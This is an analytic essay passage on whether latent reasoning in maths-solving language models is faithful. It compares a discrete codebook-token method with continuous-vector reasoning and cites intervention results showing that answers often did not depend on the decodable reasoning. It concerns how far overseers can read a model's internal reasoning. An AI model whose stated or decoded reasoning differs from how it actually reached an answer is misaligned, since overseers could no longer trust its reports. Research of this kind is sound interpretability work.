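A code that came with a sentence explaining it would seem to need no further interpretation. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to this for language models that solve maths problems. The method turns written reasoning into pictures of text, compresses the pictures into tokens from a codebook of 10,000, and trains a model to produce a few of these tokens before its answer. A separate decoder translates the tokens back into sentences. On one set of school problems, a model with four billion parameters answered 62.2 per cent correctly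 using about 6 of these tokens, compared with 83.1 per cent using about 120 tokens of written reasoning and 27.4 per cent using no reasoning tokens.

In the paper's two printed examples, the decoded arithmetic leads to the right answer, but the decoder changed "Eliza" to "Ethan" and metres to miles. The researchers consider these errors inconsequential. However, the errors suggest that the decoder fills in some of the content itself, as the IRIS decoder did when it drew Breakout from codes the agent had never used. Training also rewards tokens whose decoded text leads a second model to the right answer. The text therefore supports the answer well, but the first model may have reached it some other way.

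Interventions can test this. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports interventions on models that reason in continuous vectors. A linear map could recover representations of the written reasoning steps from these vectors, which the researchers call faithful encodings of the reasoning. Yet removing all the vectors changed only 10.7 per cent of the answers. Replacing them with vectors from another problem changed 2.5 per cent, whereas replacing written reasoning in the same way changed 95.0 per cent.

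Small edits to an early vector changed more answers, 21.5 or 24.1 per cent depending on the method. But the researchers calculated those edits to favour the correct answer, without using any interpretation of the vector. So the vectors can influence the answer, but most answers did not depend on the reasoning a probe could read in them.

The two studies used different kinds of model, so they can't show whether discrete or continuous reasoning is more faithful. As a further test, an experimenter could use the codebook to replace the tokens that decode to "he runs 60 metres" with tokens that decode to "he runs 70 metres", and check whether the answer changes to match.
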